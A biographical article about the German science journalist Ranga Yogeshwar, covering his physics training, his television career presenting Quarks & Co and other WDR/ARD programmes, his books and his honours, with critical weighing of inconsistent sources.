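# Ranga Yogeshwar: from physics research to German science television

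## Upbringing and physics research: what CVs and laboratory records show

Ranga Yogeshwar (born 18 May 1959 in Luxembourg) is a physicist by training and one of Germany's best-known science journalists. For 25 years he presented Quarks & Co, a television programme that explained one subject per episode to a general audience. *Ranga Yogeshwar*, a profile by the Australian public broadcaster SBS, describes him as "arguably Germany's most popular science journalist". He has worked freelance since 2008. He also writes books, lectures, and comments publicly on new technology, including artificial intelligence.

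Quarks & Co was a programme of Westdeutscher Rundfunk (WDR), the public broadcaster for North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state. WDR is based in Cologne and belongs to ARD, the association of Germany's regional public broadcasters. Each member makes programmes for its own region, and together they run a national channel, Das Erste. A WDR presenter can therefore become known in one region first and across the country later.

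The timeline below runs from Yogeshwar's birth to 2026. Its last entry comes from *Ranga Yogeshwar*, a page on the website of Falling Walls, a Berlin science conference. The page also lists him as a juror in 2016, 2019 and 2020.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1959 | Birth in Luxembourg |
| 1960s | Early childhood mostly in India |
| 1970s | Secondary school in Diekirch, Luxembourg |
| Before 1987 | Physics degree at RWTH Aachen; work at SIN, CERN and Jülich (exact dates unknown) |
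| 1983 | Start in journalism, with publishing houses, then in radio and television |
| 1985 | Stay in India, with seminars at the Indian Institute of Science |
| 1986 | First television appearance |
| 1987 | Editor at WDR, later head of its science department |
| 1993 | Quarks & Co begins on 14 April |
| 2008 | Start of freelance work |
| 2009 | Honorary doctorate from the University of Wuppertal |
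| 2011 | German Television Award for reporting on the Fukushima nuclear accident |
| 2017 | Publication of the book *Nächste Ausfahrt Zukunft* ("Next Exit Future") |
| 2018 | Handover of Quarks to Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim and Ralph Caspers |
| 2026 | Attendee at Falling Walls |

### Between Bangalore and Luxembourg

Yogeshwar's father was an engineer from India and his mother came from Luxembourg. Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg, where he is an adjunct professor, describes her as an artist in its online profile, *Ranga Yogeshwar*, as does Discover Germany, a magazine that interviewed him. Other accounts describe her as an art historian. She may well have been both, but most accounts of his early life differ in small details like this.

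The family lived in Bangalore, in southern India, for much of his early childhood, and he attended primary school there and in Luxembourg. Short biographies tend to simplify this. Premium Speakers' *Ranga Yogeshwar*, from an agency that books him for lectures, says only that he grew up in Luxembourg, while a rival agency, London Speaker Bureau, mentions both countries.

Moving between the two places exposed him to eight languages. He grew up speaking Luxembourgish, German, French, English and Tamil, and in India he also picked up Kannada from the housekeeper, Hindi from a teacher and Malayalam from the gardener. How well he spoke each of them is unclear. Premium Speakers offers his lectures in German, English and French.

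Yogeshwar's grandfather was S. R. Ranganathan (1892–1972), a mathematician who became a librarian and one of the founders of library science. Yogeshwar's full first name is also Ranganathan. His grandfather's best-known invention is the colon classification, a method for deciding where a book belongs on the shelf. Older schemes, such as the Dewey Decimal system, work largely from a long list of subjects drawn up in advance, each with its own number. Ranganathan had librarians build the number instead. For a book on the X-ray treatment of tuberculosis of the lungs in India in the 1950s, the librarian starts with the main class, medicine, and then adds symbols for the organ, disease, treatment, country and period, with punctuation marks such as the colon between them. A subject that nobody had foreseen still gets a place, because its parts already have symbols. Ranganathan's last years in Bangalore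 overlapped with his grandson's childhood there.

According to Premium Speakers, Yogeshwar completed a musical education at the Conservatory of the City of Luxembourg, with piano as his main subject, before he turned to physics. London Speaker Bureau also mentions the piano studies. He took his school-leaving certificate, which qualifies students for university, at the Lycée classique in Diekirch, in north-eastern Luxembourg. When Discover Germany asked what had drawn him to science, he said that many children are curious and that the difference may be that "I held onto that curiosity later on in life".

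### The degree at Aachen

Yogeshwar studied physics at RWTH Aachen, a large technical university, and left with a Diplom, the standard German science degree before the country adopted bachelor's and master's degrees in the 2000s. A Diplom took about five years and was roughly equal to a master's. In physics it ended with a thesis, for which students usually spent about a year in a research group. A doctorate took several more years.

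According to a short Deutsche Telekom biography, Yogeshwar specialised in experimental particle physics and astrophysics. Experimental particle physicists build and run detectors that record the products of collisions, then use the signals to identify the particles. This work needs an accelerator, and few universities have a large one, so students in the field normally travel to a laboratory that does. That would explain why Yogeshwar's biography lists three laboratories as well as a degree from Aachen.

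### What SIN, CERN and Jülich were doing

The Swiss Institute for Nuclear Research (SIN), in Villigen near Zurich, ran a ring-shaped accelerator that fired protons into a target at almost four fifths of the speed of light. The collisions produced pions, short-lived particles that decay into muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. SIN could make both in very large numbers, so it was well suited to studying rare events. In the 1980s, for example, physicists there searched for muons that decay into two positrons and an electron, which the accepted theory ruled out. They found none, and so could set an upper limit on how often this decay could happen. In 1988 SIN became part of the Paul Scherrer Institute.

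CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, did its most celebrated work of the period in these years. In 1983 its physicists announced the discovery of the W and Z bosons, the particles that carry the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Brianti and Gabathuler (1983), in *Intermediate Vector Bosons*, credited the engineers and experimenters as much as the theory that had predicted the particles. Producing the particles was difficult because it took so much energy. A W boson is about 85 times as heavy as a proton, and when a moving proton hits a stationary target, most of its energy goes into pushing the debris forward. CERN therefore converted an existing accelerator, the SPS, so that protons and antiprotons circulated in opposite directions in the same ring. Their head-on collisions left far more of the energy for making new particles.

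Physicists from Aachen belonged to UA1, one of the two large experiments at this collider, so a student of particle physics at Aachen had a natural route to Geneva. It is unknown whether Yogeshwar took it, and linking him to the W and Z discoveries would be a guess.

Forschungszentrum Jülich, then called Kernforschungsanlage Jülich, lies between Aachen and Cologne and was the closest of the three laboratories to his university. Its nuclear physicists had a cyclotron, JULIC, and a magnetic spectrograph, Big Karl. The spectrograph bent the paths of particles leaving a collision. Particles with less momentum curved more sharply, so the experimenters could work out a particle's momentum from where it landed. Momentum alone does not identify a particle, so they also measured how much energy it lost in a thin layer of detector material and how long it took to fly through the instrument.

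Jülich was also planning a larger project called COSY, a ring that would both accelerate particles and "cool" them. Cooling reduces the spread in the particles' speeds and directions, which gives a sharper beam and more precise measurements. Berg (1984) worked with colleagues on a proposal for the ring in *Studie zum Bau eines kombinierten Kühler-Synchrotron-Rings an der KFA Jülich*, and Jülich later built it.

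### How long the research lasted

Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg names the three laboratories but gives no date, experiment, supervisor or job title for any of them, and no title for the Diplom thesis. Discover Germany does not provide these details either. "Worked at CERN" could mean a summer placement, a year of thesis research or a staff post.

The order of events is also uncertain. Discover Germany places his work at all three laboratories after his studies. London Speaker Bureau does the same for CERN and Jülich but omits SIN. Deutsche Telekom and Yogeshwar's own English-language CV, *Ranga Yogeshwar*, both go straight from his degree to WDR in 1987, and the CV mentions no laboratories.

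According to Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg, Yogeshwar started as a journalist in 1983, the year he turned 24, first with publishing houses and then in radio and television. Two years later, according to Speakers Academy's *Ranga Yogeshwar*, he gave seminars at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, India, though their subject is unclear. By 1987, the year he turned 28, he was at WDR and his research career was over. These dates leave little room for three successive research jobs after a five-year degree. It seems more likely that he did at least some of the laboratory work as part of his studies or alongside his early journalism.

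The biographies that mention the laboratories are not independent of one another, so their number is weaker evidence than it might appear. Falling Walls, for instance, reprints the English CV almost word for word. Organisers also introduce errors when they shorten and rewrite the texts. *Ranga Yogeshwar*, from the business event Digital X, lists him as head of the WDR science department from 1987, whereas according to Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg he joined as an editor and took over the department later. Premium Speakers dates his start at Quarks to 1989, four years before the programme existed. Given such errors about a well-documented television career, the word "then" in an agency's sentence about Geneva and Jülich is weak evidence of chronology.

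None of this is a reason to doubt that he worked at the three laboratories. The claim is specific, he has made it publicly for years, and former colleagues could easily contradict it. But a CV he wrote himself cannot establish how much he did there. That would require the thesis itself or a paper that lists him as an author.

Yogeshwar's twin brother, Pierre Kalyana Yogeshwar, is also a physicist and, unlike Ranga, took a doctorate, at the Technical University of Munich. His dissertation is a theoretical study of the quantum Hall effect, in which the electrical resistance of a very thin layer in a strong magnetic field changes in exact steps. It is unrelated to particle detectors, but a search by surname and subject will find it. The initials distinguish the brothers, since "P. Yogeshwar" on a physics paper is not the television presenter.

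Ranga Yogeshwar does not appear to have an earned doctorate, although Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg heads his profile "Prof. Dr". The only doctorate mentioned in the profile text is an honorary one from Wuppertal. Digital X credits him with a second from Koblenz-Landau and lists both among his distinctions. His English CV lists a Diploma in physics and an honorary degree, but no earned doctorate. People who list their honorary doctorates usually list earned ones too, so the omission is fairly good evidence that he doesn't have one.

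His research career was short, but it gave him a professional identity that he still used decades later. In an interview with Sonnenberg (2021), in *Eigentlich kein Interesse*, he described himself as a physicist at home in nuclear physics, which fits SIN and Jülich better than CERN. He was recalling an ARD special on the Fukushima accident, in which he had improvised a model of the reactor from a champagne bucket, a beer glass and a marker pen. As a physicist, he was uneasy about it, but ARD's editor-in-chief rang shortly afterwards to say that he had now understood.

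## Television career at WDR and ARD: the broadcaster's record and Yogeshwar's own account

The Fukushima special came 25 years after Yogeshwar's first appearance on camera, which was also about a nuclear accident. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and within days rain was washing radioactive fallout onto parts of West Germany. Official advice was contradictory. The federal government's radiation advisers accepted up to 500 becquerels of radioactive iodine per litre of milk, while the state of Hesse allowed 20. Few viewers can have known that a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. Broadcasters needed somebody to explain all this, and Yogeshwar, a young physicist, was already an occasional contributor to WDR.

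In a 2018 farewell interview with *print*, WDR's own magazine, Yogeshwar recalled that he had done only a little journalism for the broadcaster when he suddenly became an "expert". Judging by the recording, he said, he would fail any audition today. He said he had wanted then, as he still did, to give people facts and not leave them alone in a fog of speculation.

### From guest expert to head of department

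Yogeshwar told WDR that his interest in television began much earlier, with coverage of the Apollo missions. In 1968 his mother bought a second-hand black-and-white set because the Moon landing was coming up. On 24 December, aged nine, he watched the crew of Apollo 8 read the opening lines of Genesis from lunar orbit. He also admired Günter Siefarth, the WDR journalist who stood in the studio with an earpiece and repeatedly told viewers that he was just hearing from Houston.

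He told this story just before a last programme that was to be about Apollo 8. He said Quarks & Co was founded "exactly" 25 years after the broadcast, but the gap was closer to 24. The interviewer, Christine Schilha, had asked why he chose journalism over an academic career. Apollo 8 doesn't really answer that, since a boy inspired by a Moon mission could just as easily have stayed in physics. He added that he had never quite left science and still gave talks at universities and research conferences. Chernobyl probably had more to do with his choice of journalism. WDR gave him a permanent job within about a year of that first appearance.

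He joined in 1987 as a science editor (*Redakteur*). In German broadcasting this is mostly a job behind the camera, in which the editor chooses subjects, commissions films from authors and is responsible for the result. His senior colleague was Jean Pütz, whose do-it-yourself programme *Hobbythek* had made him one of WDR's best-known faces. The two men presented many editions of the *Wissenschaftsshow* ("Science Show") together until 1990, and WDR later developed *Quarks & Co* for Yogeshwar on the same concept. Yogeshwar certainly shaped the new programme and is often credited with inventing it, but it had a predecessor in which Pütz had a part.

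Yogeshwar became acting head of WDR's science department in 1995 and succeeded Alfred Thorwarth as its head in 2001. He had been freelance since 2008, so some accounts cannot be right in keeping him in that post until 2018. In 2018 Maria Dickmeis, who ran WDR's science and religion programmes, also told a magazine about the department heads who had succeeded him. The 2018 date probably refers to the end of his presenting.

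### One subject in 45 minutes

Quarks & Co first aired on 14 April 1993. WDR's magazine *PRINT* gave this date in 2018. In a 2013 anniversary essay for the magazine, Yogeshwar put the start in May, but the exact date is better evidence. He also described the science television he had found, in which older men in suits delivered monologues and traced the paths of new satellites with a pointer. Viewers who wanted to contact the programme sent a postcard.

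He told Discover Germany that each episode of the alternative was to be "monothematic, content focused and innovative in its presentation", and had to make a complex matter understandable. Subjects included earthquakes, autism and chickens. Staying with one subject for 45 minutes meant that the first film could supply an idea that the third needed. In an ordinary magazine programme, every report has to start from nothing so that viewers who missed the previous one can still follow it.

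*GAU in Japan* (Brüning, Gotzner and Lemme, 2011) is the companion script that WDR published for viewers of an episode from 15 March 2011, four days after the earthquake and tsunami that crippled the Fukushima Daiichi power plant. (*GAU* is the German abbreviation for the worst accident that a plant's designers plan for.) The episode began inside a fuel rod, a metres-long tube filled with uranium. Splitting uranium releases energy but leaves behind unstable atoms, which keep decaying after the rod is used, so it has to cool for years.

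The next part explained how radiation harms the body. A very large dose destroys cells directly and causes acute radiation sickness. Smaller amounts of radioactive material, if swallowed or inhaled, can damage DNA and lead to cancer much later.

Once viewers understood both ideas, they could follow the third part, about the "liquidators" who cleaned up at Chernobyl. The explosion had thrown pieces of fuel rod onto the plant's roofs. Radiation destroyed the electronics of a remote-controlled vehicle, so the army sent about 5,000 men to clear the debris by hand, in pairs, for 90 seconds each. Viewers who understood that the dose grows with time could see why the shifts were so short, and also the grim fact that short shifts spread the same total dose over more people.

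The last part covered Chernobyl 25 years after the disaster and what Japan might face. A Quarks & Co team had taken measurements there five years earlier with a radiation expert from Forschungszentrum Jülich, one of the laboratories where Yogeshwar had worked. More than half of the radioactive caesium was still in the soil. Brüning and colleagues explained that the greatest danger was to poor villagers in Belarus who ate contaminated mushrooms, berries and vegetables, rather than to visitors.

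The script is weakest on the death toll. It gives one estimate of 9,000 deaths and another of 230,000 across Europe by 2056, and says it is hard to judge who is right. That is honest, but a programme built on explaining one thing properly might have taken two minutes to explain why such estimates can differ so much. Researchers disagree about whether very small doses cause a proportionally small number of cancers. If they do, a tiny risk multiplied by hundreds of millions of people adds up to many deaths. The result also depends on how many countries the researchers include.

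Yogeshwar wrote in 2013 that his programme did not guess or speculate, and that it had stayed calm during a reactor disaster while other media became hysterical. The 2011 script only partly supports this. Most of it is sober physics and history, but it ends with a radioactive cloud drifting south towards Tokyo, 250 kilometres away, and a warning that nobody could evacuate a region of 40 million people. The script labels this as the worst case, and it was fair to raise the possibility four days into the accident. The reading list is harder to defend because both books on it argue against nuclear power.

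According to the script, Reinhart Brüning, Peter Gotzner and Wolfgang Lemme wrote the films, Lemme edited the episode, and Claudia Heiss was responsible for the programme. Yogeshwar described in the studio what could happen in the reactors over the following days. He had done more of the writing earlier, and IMDb credits him as writer on six episodes between 1995 and 2000. Waves to Weather, a weather research group, also supplied material for the episode "Weather forecast: 7 things you should know", as its *Quarks & Co (31.05.2016)* records. Ralph Caspers presented that episode, so by then the programme could run without Yogeshwar in the studio.

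The size of the audience is less clear. In his essay for WDR, Yogeshwar recalled that the broadcaster was only just introducing audience ratings when Quarks & Co started, and that the measurable response surprised the programme's superiors, but he gave no number. He also pointed to use beyond the broadcast, noting that WDR gave away the scripts, offered podcasts and supplied schools with a "Quarks box" of teaching material. The only large figure in the magazine is for Facebook, where more than six million users watched a 60-second clip about a world without insects. It dates from 2018, at the end of his time there, and does not indicate how many people watched the programme on television in the 1990s.

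### The programmes on Das Erste

WDR showed Quarks & Co on its own channel. Yogeshwar began working for Das Erste four years before the show started and did both for most of his career.

| Programme | Yogeshwar's years | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| *Kopfball* | 1989–1999 | Answers to viewers' everyday science questions, often by experiment |
| *Globus* | until 2002 | Magazine on research and the environment |
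| *W wie Wissen* ("K for Knowledge") | 2006–2007 | Science magazine with several reports per edition |
| *Die große Show der Naturwunder* ("The Great Show of Natural Wonders") | 2006–2016 | Evening entertainment show with celebrity guests, quiz questions and studio experiments |
| *Wissen vor acht* ("Knowledge before Eight") | from 2008 | One question answered in a few minutes, shortly before the eight o'clock news |

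A speakers' agency says he started at *Quarks* in 1989, possibly because someone confused it with *Kopfball*, which he did start that year. His last year on *Wissen vor acht* is uncertain, but a Deutsche Telekom biography that mentions a prize from October 2011 still listed the programme as current. IMDb credits him as host of 18 episodes of the *Naturwunder* show, fewer than two a year, so it was an occasional event.

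*Wissen vor acht* had time for one idea and perhaps one prop, while the *Naturwunder* show had a whole evening but also had to entertain people who had not switched on for science. Yogeshwar told WDR that he had launched *Kopfball* and *Wissen vor acht* and later handed both on, and that he had always been good at letting go.

### A reactor made of barware

The best-known example of his method is the Fukushima broadcast with the improvised reactor. It was an *ARD-Brennpunkt*, a special that Das Erste airs after the evening news when a major story breaks.

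When he talked to Sonnenberg about it ten years later, he did not say which object stood for which part. The champagne bucket was probably the outer containment, the beer glass the pressure vessel inside it, and the marker pen the fuel. Viewers can learn from these props, faster than from a technical drawing, that a reactor has several barriers, one inside another, and that the fuel normally sits in water. They can also see the central fact about the accident, which is that the fuel is exposed if the water level drops.

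The marker pens don't get hot, so they can't show why the water level drops, and someone has to explain it in words. The Fukushima reactors had shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, which stopped the chain reaction. But the unstable atoms in the fuel went on decaying and giving off heat, at about half a per cent of full power after a day. For the smallest reactor, that was roughly seven megawatts, enough to boil away some ten tonnes of water an hour. The tsunami had knocked out the power supply for the pumps that should have replaced this water.

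The same goes for the explosions that viewers saw on the news. When the metal casing of a fuel rod overheats, it reacts with steam and produces hydrogen, which exploded and blew the roofs off the reactor buildings. A viewer thinking only of the bucket might reasonably assume that the reactor itself had exploded, as at Chernobyl. The model also doesn't show how much radioactive material had escaped or how far it would travel, which most people wanted to know.

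Yogeshwar had good reason to feel uneasy as a physicist, but the call from ARD's editor-in-chief changed his mind. He described it to Sonnenberg as an eye-opener. He argued that specialists are comfortable when a journalist talks at their level and shake their heads when he simplifies, while lay viewers find the simple version fine. He also said that scientists find it very hard to accept how little knowledge they can take for granted, and that many people don't know the difference between a virus and a bacterium.

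The argument is persuasive, but the phone call is weak evidence for it. It was one viewer's reaction, as the presenter remembered it a decade later, and people can feel they have understood something without being able to say what would happen next. A better test would have been to ask the editor why a reactor that had been switched off was still getting hotter. The call does show that an intelligent man at the top of a news organisation had been following the coverage without a picture of the basic arrangement, and an exact account that never gave him that picture would have been no use to him.

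Yogeshwar later visited the plant. WDR announced that he and his team had special permission to film "in" the wrecked reactors, which presumably means the site and its buildings, since nobody could have survived for long near the melted fuel. The film came out in 2014. According to Labocine's *Ranga Yogeshwar In Fukushima. Japan's Fight Against Radioactivity*, it runs for 43 minutes, and the crew had a few hours in the contaminated area, where they also took radiation samples. Brüning and Lemme, who had worked on the March 2011 episode, directed the film with Yogeshwar and Thomas Hallet.

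### Racism in the studio and in the post

Yogeshwar was supposed to wear a tie for his first appearance in WDR's Cologne studio, but he refused because he did not want to look so professorial. By his account, he heard a staff member over the live microphones describe his looks with a racist slur and add that nobody would believe him. He resolved to show them what he could do. *Then I'll show you*, Esmailzadeh's article for the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute abroad, reports the incident from an interview with him and adds that he has never worn a tie since. If this really was his first time on camera, the appearance was the Chernobyl broadcast of 1986.

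The remark was about credibility as well as colour. The typical expert who appeared on German television in the 1980s was an older white man in a suit, and the tie would have been a way to borrow some of his authority.

Yogeshwar told WDR that he had been one of the first dark-skinned people on German television and that some viewers' letters were harsh. Such letters became rarer over time. By 2018 the hostility came in posts and emails, sometimes with threats, and he linked it to his comments on social questions. He seems to have met the milder forms with humour. People got his surname wrong so often, with versions such as "yogurt", that he put some of them up in the editorial office.

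Yogeshwar is the only source for the story of the live microphone, which Esmailzadeh hedged with "supposedly". He is also the only source for the letters, although WDR printed that claim in its own magazine. Both claims are plausible. It is less certain that he was, as he says, an "icebreaker" for later presenters from immigrant families, such as Aiman Abdallah of *Galileo*, a science programme on the commercial channel ProSieben. In 2013 he had made the same point more sharply, writing that once Quarks had proved popular, commercial stations used knowledge programmes and dark-skinned presenters to chase viewers. The timing fits, since *Galileo* began in 1998, but only the people who hired Abdallah could say whether they had Yogeshwar in mind.

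### The complaint about spectacle

In the 2013 essay, Yogeshwar complained more broadly that German television had become a funfair of casting shows, cooking contests, jungle camps and quizzes, and that broadcasters now treated programmes as products and viewers as customers. He parodied colleagues who praise a programme's superb rating and then admit they haven't seen it yet. By his account, Quarks & Co had continued to treat viewers as adults who could think as well as applaud, though he conceded that ratings had helped the programme at first.

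Esmailzadeh reported that Yogeshwar later often accused science programmes on public television, as well as on commercial channels, of giving up seriousness for spectacle and effect. Yogeshwar told Sonnenberg that scientists agreed on far more about the pandemic than they disputed, but that agreement makes for dull television, so journalists sometimes staged confrontations that did not reflect the science. He also said that the media have no real interest in science and that external crises create only a temporary hype.

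Esmailzadeh did not ask a broadcaster to respond to the charge, and Yogeshwar named no programme that a broadcaster could defend. The closest thing to a reply comes from a colleague, Harald Lesch, a physicist who presented science on ZDF, the other national public broadcaster. In a tribute for the anniversary issue of WDR's magazine, Lesch treated entertainment as part of the task. He called presenting science in an entertainment medium a tough job, and praised Quarks & Co for being original and entertaining while getting the science right.

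Yogeshwar has used spectacle himself. He spent ten years as a host of the *Naturwunder* show, which was designed to be spectacular, and his reactor made of barware was also showmanship. He needs to distinguish effects that help explain the science from effects that replace the explanation. That distinction is reasonable, but applying it means examining programmes one by one, and in these interviews he made only the general charge.

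### The handover in 2018

By its 25th year, the television programme was called simply Quarks. WDR had given the same name to a daily radio programme and, in November 2018, to a separate website, quarks.de. The staff planned for all three from a shared newsroom. The online editors also ran a YouTube channel and two Instagram accounts, one just for beautiful pictures from nature and technology.

The change of presenters was gradual. Caspers had been presenting since 2010. The May issue of WDR's *print* (2018) introduced Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim, a chemist with a doctorate and a YouTube channel, as the third member of the team. Yogeshwar announced his departure that autumn. He told WDR that it was important to him to let go at the right moment, and that the moment had come because two excellent colleagues were in place. He would continue working in television, and was already making a two-part programme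 about artificial intelligence with WDR for 2019.

He recorded his last studio edition, about Apollo 8, on 4 December 2018. The next day he travelled to the German Aerospace Center at Oberpfaffenhofen, near Munich, for a live link with the astronaut Alexander Gerst on the International Space Station. WDR showed the two programmes back to back on 11 December, starting with Gerst. Caspers and Nguyen-Kim then took over, and Nguyen-Kim stayed until 2021.

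## Freelance work, books and awards since 2008: what publishers and awarding bodies record

Yogeshwar left WDR's staff ten years before he handed over Quarks in 2018. *Next Exit Future. Stories from a Changing World*, Kiepenheuer & Witsch's page for his 2017 book, lists him as a science editor at WDR from 1987 to 2008 and a freelance journalist and author since then. His German and English CVs also give 2008 as the year he became independent.

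WDR's staff lists confirm that Yogeshwar did not remain head of the science department until 2018. The list in WDR's annual report for 2007 shows Thomas Hallet as head of television science in March 2008, and the next year's report shows him in the same post in June 2009. Radio science had its own head, Peter Ehmer, so Yogeshwar could not have been running that department instead. Either he left the staff in the first weeks of 2008, or he gave up the department before he left. His reasons are unclear.

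The 2018 date is an easy mistake to make because viewers could not have noticed the change. A department head at a German public broadcaster commissions programmes and answers for a budget, which is a job for an employee, while presenters are often freelancers contracted for a particular programme. Yogeshwar gave up the salary and the authority to commission, but kept presenting, which had made him famous. How much say he kept over the content of Quarks would depend on his contract, whose terms are not public.

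Yogeshwar seems to have still felt part of public broadcasting ten years after leaving its staff. In his 2018 farewell interview with WDR, he said that commercial media may take their bearings from people, "but we give people orientation", where "we" meant the public broadcasters. Hallet also kept working with him, and both were among the directors of the 2014 film about Fukushima.

### Lectures, concerts and company events

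Employees of German public broadcasters normally need permission for paid work elsewhere, so leaving the staff would have made outside work easier for Yogeshwar. He presented *Experiment Klassik*, a concert series at the Cologne Philharmonie with the conductor Markus Stenz and the Gürzenich Orchestra, and a morning concert of young talents at the Ruhr Piano Festival. He told WDR that he enjoyed playing the piano and played it well but knew his limits in front of an audience, and presenting concerts let him stay close to music without performing. In 2015 he also hosted the CIVIS media prize, which honours programmes about integration and cultural diversity, and WDR's magazine ran a piece on why this mattered to him.

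He also lectures. In October 2018 he spoke at the Science and Technology in Society forum in Kyoto, and a month later at Heidelberg University. Premium Speakers quotes him as saying that he lectures on subjects close to his heart, while Celebrity Speakers, a British agency, offers him for "moderating, hosting, presenting or handing out awards". Neither agency lists a fee, so it is impossible to tell which part of this work earns him the most. Some of it may be unpaid, since universities and charities often pay speakers little or nothing.

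Deutsche Telekom has a biography of Yogeshwar on its corporate website, and Digital X, which Telekom launched, lists him as a speaker. Dohnke (2018), in *We need to change*, interviewed him for the company magazine of Schaeffler, a maker of car and machine parts. He has also acted as mentor of TOP 100, a competition that gives innovative medium-sized companies a seal they can use in advertising. Companies usually pay the organiser to enter contests of this type, and having a well-known science journalist on stage makes the seal more valuable.

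It is unclear whether anyone has publicly criticised him for these ties, but they raise a fair question about his independence, because he explains digital technology to the public and also appears at events for companies that sell it. His publisher calls him a *freier Journalist* (freelance journalist), which only describes how he works. His German CV calls him an *unabhängiger Journalist* (independent journalist), which sounds more like a claim about whose interests he serves. Readers can't test that claim without a list of his clients. His 2017 book is some evidence for it, since he strongly criticises companies that collect personal data. However, technology companies may want critical speakers at their conferences if they end on a hopeful note.

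### Two books of everyday questions

*Sonst noch Fragen?* ("Any More Questions?") appeared in 2009, soon after he went freelance, and *Ach so!* ("Oh, I See!") in 2010. Both are collections of short answers to questions from daily life. One of these questions, why women have cold feet, is in the subtitle of the first book. The usual answer is that women have less muscle on average, and muscle produces much of the body's heat. Their bodies therefore reduce blood flow to the hands and feet sooner to keep the internal organs warm.

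Both books have the same form as his short television programme *Wissen vor acht*. No single argument runs through either, and a reader can open them anywhere. Kiepenheuer & Witsch says both have appeared in numerous languages. They are also described as bestsellers in his German CV, which is plausible for such a familiar television presenter, though the CV gives no sales figures or chart positions.

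### *Nächste Ausfahrt Zukunft*

The third book came out in October 2017 and runs to 400 pages. According to Kiepenheuer & Witsch, it spent 19 weeks on the *Der Spiegel* bestseller list and reached number one. Yogeshwar reports from a cloning laboratory in South Korea, a station in Sumatra that releases animals into the wild, ice caves on Spitsbergen and the wrecked reactors at Fukushima. He also writes about his childhood. One story is about the mobile library his grandfather set up in India, and one chapter is titled, in translation, "How I decided to become a Moon astronaut".

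Yogeshwar's *Nächste Ausfahrt Zukunft* (2017) begins with a rainbow that he tried to catch as a child. It kept its distance however fast he ran, because a rainbow appears at a fixed angle between the sun, the raindrops and the observer. Two people standing side by side each see their own. He thinks the future is similar, because nobody can get hold of it and what people see in it depends on where they stand. The comparison is good but limited, since anyone who knows the angle can calculate exactly where a rainbow will appear, and he goes on to argue that nobody can do this for the future.

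He then discusses people's gloom about the future. In one international survey, only four per cent of German respondents believed that life would get better. In another, from 2015, 57 per cent of Germans said that new business ideas and products were arriving too quickly. Yogeshwar asks whether this gloom is justified or comes from a limited point of view.

The first chapter starts from a household object, as he did with the reactor made of barware. His coffee machine is broken, so he makes filter coffee by hand and notices how the water runs through quickly, then more slowly, until it only drips. With the automatic machine, all of this happens out of sight and he only presses a button. Worse, when "empty the grounds" appears on the display, usually when he is in a hurry, he has to do it before he gets his coffee.

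From there he moves to car engines that owners can no longer tinker with, headlamp bulbs that only a garage can change, and telephones without screws. He writes that Steve Jobs had special tools designed so that nobody could open a Macintosh with an ordinary screwdriver. Yogeshwar concludes that within one or two generations people have gone from almost self-sufficient to dependent consumers. This is exaggerated, because city dwellers were not self-sufficient in the 1960s and few of them could have repaired a television. His narrower point, that manufacturers now deliberately keep customers from opening or repairing their products, is much stronger.

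His main argument is that new technology spreads faster than it used to. Berlin got its first electric street lamps in 1882, on Leipziger Straße. Thirty years later only 3.5 per cent of the city's homes had electricity, and at the end of the 1920s only half did. People could grow older at about the same pace as the world around them changed. The telephone took 75 years to reach 100 million users, but the mobile phone took 16, Facebook 4.4, WhatsApp and Instagram 2.2, and the game Candy Crush Saga 1.3. He attributes the acceleration to network effects, in which each new user makes a service more useful to everyone else, which attracts more users.

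These figures are less impressive than they look. A telephone company had to run a wire to every customer, whereas people who already owned a phone or computer could download Candy Crush Saga for free. The world also had far fewer people in the telephone's early decades, so 100 million was a much larger share of the population. Yogeshwar also measures Facebook's growth from two different starting points. He counts the 4.4 years to 100 million users from its launch in 2004, but the six years to the first billion from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public. Counted from 2004, the first billion took more than eight years.

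His best example is the smartphone, because people had to buy a new and fairly expensive device. He dates the first one to 2007, the year the iPhone came out, and writes that half the world's population was using one ten years later. Smartphones had existed since the 1990s, but even counting from then, they spread much faster than electricity did in Berlin.

He adds that the changes now reinforce one another. Digital technology speeds up genetics, materials research and medical electronics, and advances in these fields change how people work, which leads to further inventions. He thinks this makes forecasting almost impossible. Algorithms are now used in decisions from bank loans to the choice of a partner, without anyone having asked the people affected. He complains that most of them accept progress as they would an earthquake.

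Yogeshwar nevertheless calls himself an optimist. He argues that earlier generations often waited decades for anything new, while people today can change their world directly, provided they think about where they are going. Dohnke asked him how anybody can steer towards a future that nobody can know. Yogeshwar answered that people can still set goals, and must above all decide what they really want. That answer is reasonable but incomplete. A society can decide that it wants privacy without predicting what phones will look like in 2040, but it also has to judge which laws would protect privacy, and that requires some of the forecasting he considers nearly impossible.

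The book's best-known experiment is also about privacy. For one day Yogeshwar carried a phone that other people had infected with spyware, which let them follow his location, listen to his conversations and look at his pictures. Anja Hauck, who reviewed the book for the German physics portal pro-physik, reported that he found this disturbing and went on to warn about data collection in general. He thinks that following a navigation app's detour can be a step towards people no longer using their own judgement. The experiment shows vividly what surveillance feels like, but it is weak evidence for the wider warning, because spyware targets one person, whereas ordinary apps collect less about each user, from far more people, and mostly under terms they accepted but few have read.

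Hauck reviewed the book favourably but did not examine his statistics. She noted that Yogeshwar picks out subjects and tells stories about them rather than giving an overview of current research. A ride in a self-driving car, for example, leads him to ask who is liable after an accident and whose safety the car should put first. She enjoyed the mixture of facts and experience, found the book thought-provoking, and stressed that his scepticism does not turn into pessimism about technology.

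Kiepenheuer & Witsch sold translation rights to publishers in China, South Korea and Spain. That is a respectable result, but it falls short of the "numerous languages" that the German CV claims for all three books together. It is uncertain whether he has written another book since. Celebrity Speakers lists a 2022 publication called *Big Business*, but it may not be a book of his own.

### Doctorates, prizes and an asteroid

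The table lists his main honours. The dates and the reasons for the awards come from his CVs, his publisher, Deutsche Telekom and Digital X, not from the awarding bodies.

| Honour | Year | Field or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Georg von Holtzbrinck Prize | 1998 | Journalism |
| Grimme Prize | 2003 | Television |
| Honorary doctorate, University of Wuppertal | 2009 | Electrical, information and media engineering |
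| German Television Award | 2011 | "Calm and informative" reporting on Fukushima |
| Honorary doctorate, University of Koblenz-Landau | Unknown | Unknown |
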